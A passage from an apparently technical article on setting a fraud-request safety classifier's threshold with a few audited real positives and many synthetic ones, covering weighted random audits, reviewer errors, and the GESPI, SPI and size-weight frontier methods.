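Hasan concludes that the main obstacle to certified screening is too little calibration data, and that the full database, with about 1,800 calibration toxins per test, could support a 0.1% target. That would be enough toxins for the threshold rule itself, but if the distances between families stayed the same, the ceilings would fall only from 24–49% to 19–45%.

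## Combining a few real harmful inputs with many synthetic ones

An allowance for mismatch depends on an estimate of how far users' requests might differ from the calibration examples. A service with a few dozen real harmful requests doesn't need that estimate, because it can use those requests to limit how far synthetic examples move the threshold. But it has to find the real requests without using the classifier to select them.

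### The random audit

A random audit of all traffic avoids verification bias because it is equally likely to select any message, including the classifier's worst misses.

If one message in 1,000 is a fraud request, the team has to review about 39,000 messages to find 39 of them, which takes about 217 hours at 20 seconds each. With 39 positives and a 5% target miss rate, the rule sets the threshold at the 2nd smallest score. The team can stop at the 39th positive, since that decision doesn't depend on the scores, but it can't choose when to stop based on the threshold it would get.

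The service can reduce the work by reading messages with high scores more often than those with low scores. Suppose it sorts a month's traffic into three bands by score:

| Score band | Messages | Fraud requests | Chance of review | Reviews | Fraud found on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 900 | 5% | 1,000 | 45 | 20 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 80 | 5% | 9,000 | 4 | 20 |
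| Low | 800,000 | 20 | 2% | 16,000 | 0.4 | 50 |

This audit takes 26,000 reviews instead of 39,000 and finds about 49 fraud requests. Each request is weighted by 1 divided by its chance of review, so one found in the low band counts as 50. The weights are exact because the service set these chances, so the weighted rule applies without estimating density ratios.

The rule also requires the weight of the incoming message, which depends only on its score. Suppose the audit finds 45 fraud requests in the high band, four in the middle and none in the low, with a total weight of 980. For a message in the high or middle band, the missed positives can weigh at most 0.05 × 1,000 − 20, or 30, so the threshold is the 2nd smallest score. For a message in the low band, the limit is 1.5, so the threshold is the smallest score. That score is in the middle band, so every low-band message still passes, and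 the threshold rule is in effect the same as with 39,000 reviews.

The cheaper audit is more likely to produce a very low threshold. If it finds even one fraud request in the low band, which happens about a third of the time, the threshold falls into that band and false alarms rise sharply. The uniform audit would have to find two there for its threshold to fall that far, which happens about 18% of the time.

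If the service reviewed even fewer low-band messages, say 1% of them, each would have a weight of 100. That is about 9% of the total weight, more than the 5% target, so the service would have to flag every message in the band, making the audit useless. A 5% target here requires a review chance of at least about 1.9% in every band, however few fraud requests the band contains.

### Privacy, reviewer errors and a language model as first reader

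Nearly everything that reviewers read in a random audit is harmless, and some of it is private. The service can remove names and account numbers beforehand and delete the text after labelling. But if it keeps only the scores, it can't rescore the same requests after retraining the classifier and will need a new audit. If some customers' contracts forbid review, the audit can't support a limit for those customers.

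Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when positives are so rare. If reviewers mistake one harmless message in 1,000 for fraud, 39,000 reviews produce about 39 mislabelled messages, as many as the real positives and enough to lower the threshold to scores typical of ordinary messages. A second reviewer can correct this by rereading only the 78 or so messages marked as fraud.

Overlooked fraud is harder to correct because it could be anywhere among the other 38,922 messages. If reviewers overlook 5% of fraud requests, and all of those score below the threshold, a threshold that misses 5% of the rest misses 9.75% of all fraud requests. The team can estimate how much reviewers overlook by mixing known fraud requests, including subtle ones, into the messages they review. It should also hide the classifier's scores from reviewers, since someone who sees a low score might assume the message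 is harmless.

A language model could read the messages first and pass on only the suspicious ones. If it passed on 95% of the fraud and 2% of the harmless messages, people would read about 820 messages instead of 39,000. However, the model may miss the same subtle requests as the safety classifier, which would bring back verification bias.

If people read a random 5% of the messages the model held back, they would find some of its mistakes, but this wouldn't restore the guarantee. Each fraud request they found would have a weight of 20, while each of the about 37 that the model passed on would have a weight of 1. The weighted rule would then have to flag everything. To avoid this, people would have to read about half of the held-back messages.

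The service could instead assume that the model overlooks at most 2% of fraud requests, and calibrate at 3%. To support that assumption with 95% confidence, the service would need to find 149 real positives without the model's help and confirm that the model overlooked none of them. It would be safer for people to read all 39,000 messages and for the model to suggest which ones to reread.

### Why pooling fails

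Once the service has 39 real positives and 1,960 synthetic ones, it could calibrate on all 1,999 together. With a 5% target, the threshold is the 100th smallest score. This would be the 61st smallest synthetic score if every real positive scored below all the synthetic ones, and the 100th smallest if every real positive scored above them. The real positives can therefore only move the threshold between roughly the 3rd and 5th percentiles of the synthetic scores.

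When all the real positives score below the synthetic ones, the service misses every real positive, but the pool still meets the 5% limit because real positives make up only 2% of it. In the earlier, milder example, where real scores had a mean of 2 and calibration scores a mean of 2.5, adding 39 real positives would lower the true miss rate only from 12.6% to about 12.3%.

### GESPI

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, propose a method called GESPI that lets real data limit the influence of synthetic data. It needs a second number, e, which is the extra error the user will accept if the synthetic data turn out to be bad. For the fraud screen, with alpha and e both at 5%, GESPI calculates three thresholds:

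- a, from the 39 real positives with a target of alpha. This is the 2nd smallest real score.
- b, from the same 39 positives with a target of alpha + e, or 10%. This is the 4th smallest real score.
- p, from all 1,999 positives with a target of alpha. This is the 100th smallest score in the pool.

GESPI flags a message if its score reaches a and also reaches at least one of p and b. Reaching at least one of p and b means reaching the lower of the two. The message must reach a as well, so the final threshold is

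t = max(a, min(p, b)).

Since a can't be higher than b, this formula keeps the pooled threshold between the two real ones. If p is between them, the service uses p. If p is lower than a, it uses a, and if p is higher than b, it uses b. The result is always between the 2nd and 4th smallest real scores.

The guarantee holds because the threshold t never exceeds its upper limit b, so any request missed at t would also be missed at b. The ordinary guarantee keeps the average miss rate at b within alpha + e, so the average miss rate at t is at most 10%. The proof assumes nothing about the synthetic examples, so the team can even select or rewrite them after seeing the real scores. It requires the 39 real positives to be exchangeable with future ones, so an audit from before a new scam appeared may not be enough.

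The 10% is an average over audits. If the synthetic data are so bad that the service always uses b, one audit in 20 will give a threshold with a true miss rate above about 19%.

Bashari and colleagues prove that keeping the limit at alpha and using the synthetic data only when they help gains nothing in the worst case. Suppose a method kept the miss rate within 5% for every possible file of synthetic examples. It would then do so for a particular file written before the audit. With that file fixed, only the real positives can change the result, so the method is another way of calibrating on real positives.

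They suggest setting e to a fraction of alpha, such as a fifth or a half. With 39 real positives and a 5% target, a fifth is too small to have any effect. Each step from one real score to the next changes the limit by 2.5 percentage points, so when e is a fifth of alpha (1 point), a and b are both the 2nd smallest score. When e is half of alpha (2.5 points), b is the 3rd smallest.

With only 15 real positives, the 5% target gives no usable threshold a, so a classifier calibrated on the real data alone would have to flag everything. The 10% target sets b at the lowest score among those positives, and GESPI can then use any pooled threshold up to that score.

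### What good synthetic data gain

The benefit depends on how synthetic scores compare with real ones. The rows below show the average true miss rates for 39 real positives with alpha and e at 5%, ignoring the pooled threshold's small sampling error. Calibrating on the real positives alone gives 5% in every row.

| Synthetic scores | Pooled threshold | GESPI | GESPI with only the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
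| All below the real ones | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Same distribution as the real ones | 5% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Mean of 2.5 instead of 2 | 12.3% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| All above the real ones | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even with perfect synthetic data, GESPI misses slightly more harmful inputs than calibrating on real data alone, because its threshold can't go below the 2nd smallest real score. If that score is too high by chance, GESPI uses it even when the pooled threshold is better.

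Bashari and colleagues also describe a version with only the upper limit, which sets t at the lower of p and b. With perfect synthetic data, the standard deviation of its true miss rate is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the version with both limits and 3.4 for real data alone. But synthetic examples with very low scores can cause any number of false alarms. This version is probably the better choice for a service where misses matter more than false alarms.

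They also suggest first testing whether the synthetic and real data have similar error rates, and using only the real data if they clearly differ. With 39 real positives, such a test isn't very sensitive. Suppose a threshold misses 5% of synthetic positives but 12.6% of real ones, and the team rejects the synthetic data if the threshold misses five or more of the 39. The test would detect the difference only 56% of the time. The upper limit is meant to cover the 44% of cases where the test fails to detect it.

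### Tests on images and proteins

In one experiment, Bashari and colleagues had a model return a set of labels for each photograph, and the set had to include the right label 95% of the time within each of 30 classes from the ImageNet collection. They had 15 real photographs and 1,000 generated images per class, and set e at 2 points. Here are the shares of test photographs whose right label was missing, averaged over 100 runs:

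| Class | Pooled data | GESPI | Real data alone with a 7% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | 99.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Beaver | 18.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| American robin | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Barracouta | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.7% |

The 15 real photographs alone were too few for a 5% target, so the sets had to include all 30 labels and therefore missed nothing.

For the admiral, pooling left out the right label almost every time, while GESPI performed the same as the real data with a 7% target. For the barracouta, the generated images made the method far too cautious. GESPI couldn't correct this because it had no lower limit with 15 photographs.

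The gain was clearest for magpies. With real data alone and a 7% target, some runs left out the right label for up to 40% of the photographs. With GESPI, the rate stayed close to 5% and varied much less across runs.

The generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked realistic, but a classifier calibrated on them alone left out the correct label about 40% of the time. So a team can't use how convincing synthetic fraud requests look to decide whether they are good enough for calibration.

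The protein experiment used AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure and gives a confidence score for each residue, or building block. The system withholds low-confidence residues, and the target is to limit the share of residues it accepts despite a large error. The researchers calibrated on 10 real proteins and up to 1,000 related sequences. Nobody had measured the structures of the related sequences, so the researchers used AlphaFold's own error estimates for them.

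Using the real data alone, the system withheld 100% of the residues in protein T1029, while GESPI withheld 85.6%. GESPI accepted large errors in about 7% of the protein's residues, above the 5% target but below the 10% limit. For protein T1078, the share withheld fell from about 91% with the real data alone to 48% with GESPI, and neither method accepted any residue with a large error.

These results also depend on the assumption that at most half of any protein's residues have large errors. If all of a protein's residues could have large errors, the worst-case loss that conformal risk control adds would alone be 1/11, or 9%, so ten proteins couldn't support a 5% target.

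None of the experiments tested a safety classifier. The closest one detected outliers in data that included credit card transactions and network connections, and its target limited false alarms rather than misses. Bashari and colleagues had a small set of clean records and a larger unlabelled set, from which they removed the most suspicious records. In the test with several outliers at once, removing 2.5% let GESPI detect more outliers than using the clean records alone, at the same error rate. On one dataset, removing 5% eliminated most of that advantage.

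### SPI and its score mapping

GESPI developed from an earlier method called SPI, which Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*. SPI sets a threshold on the synthetic examples alone, then adjusts each new score before comparing it with that threshold. For the fraud screen it would work like this:

1. The 39 real positives and the next one make 40 scores. For each rank from 1 to 40, the service calculates where a score of that rank would probably fall among the 1,960 synthetic scores if the two groups had the same distribution. This range is the rank's window. A setting called beta is the largest chance that the score falls outside it.
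2. When a message arrives, the service finds the rank its score would have among the real ones. It then moves the score to a nearby synthetic score within that rank's window. A score outside the window moves to the nearest end.
3. The service flags the message if the adjusted score reaches the synthetic threshold.

A new real positive is equally likely to have any of the 40 ranks, whatever the synthetic data are like. If a rank's whole window is at or above the synthetic threshold, the service always catches a positive of that rank. With a 5% target and beta at 0.4, the value used in the experiments, 37 of the 40 ranks meet this condition. The worst-case limit on the average miss rate for real positives is therefore 3/40, or 7.5%.

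Bashari and colleagues show that the procedure reduces to a single threshold confined between two real scores. Here, the synthetic threshold is confined between the smallest and third-smallest real scores. SPI and GESPI therefore work similarly, but SPI leaves the real positives out of the main calculation and derives its limits from beta. Lowering beta to 0.2 widens the windows and raises the worst-case miss rate to 10%.

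SPI also guarantees that the miss rate is at most alpha plus beta plus a measure of the distance between the synthetic and real scores. With beta at 0.4, this limit is at least 45% even if the synthetic data are perfect, so the 7.5% limit is much more useful here.

Bashari and colleagues tested SPI on ImageNet with 15 real photographs and 1,000 generated images per class. With a 95% coverage target, the real photographs alone again gave sets containing all 30 labels. With the generated images alone, coverage fell below 95% for some classes. SPI's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits, and its sets were smaller and more informative than those from the real photographs alone.

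Older real data can also serve as the "synthetic" data. In another test, the researchers predicted a numerical outcome for people in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, using 15 people per age group from a recent panel and 1,000 from the previous one. Coverage was close to its 90% target and varied less than with the 15 recent people alone. A fraud service could likewise use last year's audited positives instead of generated ones, since they might be much closer to this year's fraud than anything a language model writes.

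### The limit set by the real positives

Synthetic examples can make a threshold more stable, but without assumptions about their quality, they can't guarantee a lower miss rate than the real positives allow. With 39 real positives, the smallest nonzero limit on the miss rate is 1/40, or 2.5%. A 1% limit would require 99 real positives and about 99,000 reviews in a uniform audit, however many synthetic examples the service had.

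One SPI experiment had a target of at most 2% errors and used 15 real photographs per class. By the same calculation as before, its worst-case limit was 1/16, or 6.25%. Simply setting the threshold by the most extreme of the 15 real scores would have given the same limit.

A service that needs 95% confidence in its threshold can guarantee even less from the real positives alone. Setting the threshold at the lowest of 39 real scores supports a miss-rate limit of only 7.4%.

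### Learning from past tasks how far to trust synthetic data

GESPI and SPI are designed for the worst case because they make no assumptions about the generator. A team that has used the same generator many times may have evidence about how accurate it is. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (Huang and Wang, 2026) uses such evidence to decide how many synthetic examples to add and how much weight to give each one.

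The method produces confidence intervals rather than thresholds. In the main example, each task is a survey question that a few people have answered, and a language model supplies more answers. Combining the two sets of answers gives a narrower interval for the population's average answer, but the interval may be shifted away from the true average if the model's answers are biased.

The procedure for finding how much synthetic data is safe uses past questions that have many human answers. For each question, it calculates a reliable reference interval from the human answers, then builds a second interval from a few human answers plus some synthetic ones and checks whether the second interval contains the first. For each weight, it finds the largest number of synthetic answers at which this happens often enough, provided that every smaller number also passes. These maximums form the size-weight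 frontier.

Huang and Wang tested the method on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, using synthetic answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. They learned the frontier on three-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. They aimed for 90% of the intervals to contain the true average, and the method exceeded this target at every weight. Once the cap of 200 synthetic answers no longer limited the method, its intervals were narrower than those from human answers alone, by about 42% to 53% with 10 or 30 human answers and 34% to 44% with 50.

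The most natural use for the fraud screen would be to estimate the miss rate of an existing threshold, since a miss rate is also an average of yes-or-no results. Each past quarter with a large audit could be a task, but the formal guarantee needs many tasks. With the 141 questions used for learning, the guarantee allows coverage to fall about 15 points below the target at 95% confidence, even in the more favourable of the method's two versions. With eight past quarters and the same settings, it would allow a drop of 61 points.

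The guarantee is also an average over tasks, and assumes that past and future tasks are independent draws from the same population. A generator might imitate fraud requests well for eight quarters and then fail in the ninth, when users start sending a kind of request it has never produced. A frontier learned from the earlier quarters would still allow the same amount of synthetic data. GESPI's upper limit, by contrast, would depend on the ninth quarter's own audited positives.
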